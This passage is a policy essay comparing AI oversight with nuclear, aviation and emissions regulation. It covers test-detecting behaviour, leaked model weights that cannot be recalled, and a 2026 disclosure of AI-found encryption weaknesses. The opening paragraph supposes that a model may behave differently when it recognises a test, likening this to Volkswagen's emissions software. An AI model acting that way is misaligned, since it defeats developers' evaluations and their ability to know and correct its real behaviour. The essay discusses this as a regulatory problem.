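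Regulators have dealt with products that recognise tests before. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose this by measuring emissions on the road. AI developers can similarly check what a model does during ordinary work, and reports of what it did there do not depend on a test. But Volkswagen's engineers had deliberately written software that investigators could find, whereas a model may contain no such instruction. Developers also cannot monitor ordinary work until people are already using the model.

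### Copies that nobody can ground

Each reactor has an address and each airliner has a serial number, so a regulator can find every reactor or airliner with a suspected defect, as the FAA did after the Alaska Airlines accident.

A hosted model is even easier to restrict than an aircraft, because the developer can change it for all its customers without inspecting anything on their premises. For example, OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most powerful cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

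The advantage disappears once someone else has the weights, because a copy works as well as the original. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) compares AI to nuclear technology in its consequences, not its physics, and treats how fast AI spreads as the key difference. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who see no direct nuclear parallel to the risk from releasing a model's weights. Pathogens are a closer parallel, but they can't be sent over the internet as weights can.

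A law can require better security and a regulator's approval before an open release. It can also control the chips needed to run large models. Baker, another writer in Hatz's review, considers chips easier to verify than software. None of these measures makes it possible to recall a copy of a model, so a report of a theft cannot lead to anything like the grounding of an aircraft.

### Weaknesses in encryption

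Knowledge is even harder to withdraw than model weights. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for encryption that can withstand quantum computers.

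None of the older industries' reporting triggers fits this case, because no design failed, nobody lost a listed material and no event endangered anyone. The tests worked as intended. California's law would not clearly have required a report either, since nobody had been hurt and no model had deceived its developer. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which is still a bill, might have required one because it covers abilities that could materially help with major cyberattacks.

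The companies told the US government anyway and describe their reports as prompt. They are not publishing exact discovery dates, so outsiders cannot check this. A legal deadline would have required them to give a regulator the dates, even if the public never saw them.

Shutting down the models would not remove the hazard, because the researchers already know about the weaknesses and others could still find them. Two companies made such discoveries separately within months of each other, and they warn in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs".

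The early history of nuclear physics is more useful here than the reactor rules. Before anyone had built a bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to keep fission research secret. Hatz cites Grace, who found that Szilard's efforts had limited or ambiguous success at best, and Ord, who describes how Soviet spies got past the security of the American bomb project. Secrecy may therefore give defenders some time, but they cannot count on much.

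Aviation authorities want a warning to reach everyone who flies the same aircraft. But everyone who learns the details of an encryption flaw could leak or misuse them, and attackers can learn from even a vague warning that there is something to find. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) described two other attacks in detail, one on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and one on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. Anthropic's different approach in December suggests a sensible rule of publishing the details of a flaw only when nobody depends on the flawed system.

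Software companies have a similar custom. Whoever finds a flaw tells the maker privately and publishes it after the maker fixes it. But no single company maintains all the world's encryption, so eventually a government has to warn everyone at once.

The companies had reported a hazard, but the US government explained it so badly that the public could not tell how serious it was. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects secret government communications, called the encryption flaws found by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026)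 reported that a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

Reporting was still useful, because users can switch to encryption that does not share the weaknesses. This resembles replacing a faulty part in every aircraft, except that nobody has a list of all the computers that need the change. If the flaws affect the encryption of messages, switching would also not protect any messages that an attacker has already recorded. Even the two companies that know exactly what is wrong will need time to switch. They had planned to replace their own encryption several years from now, and have brought the work forward to the first half of 2027.
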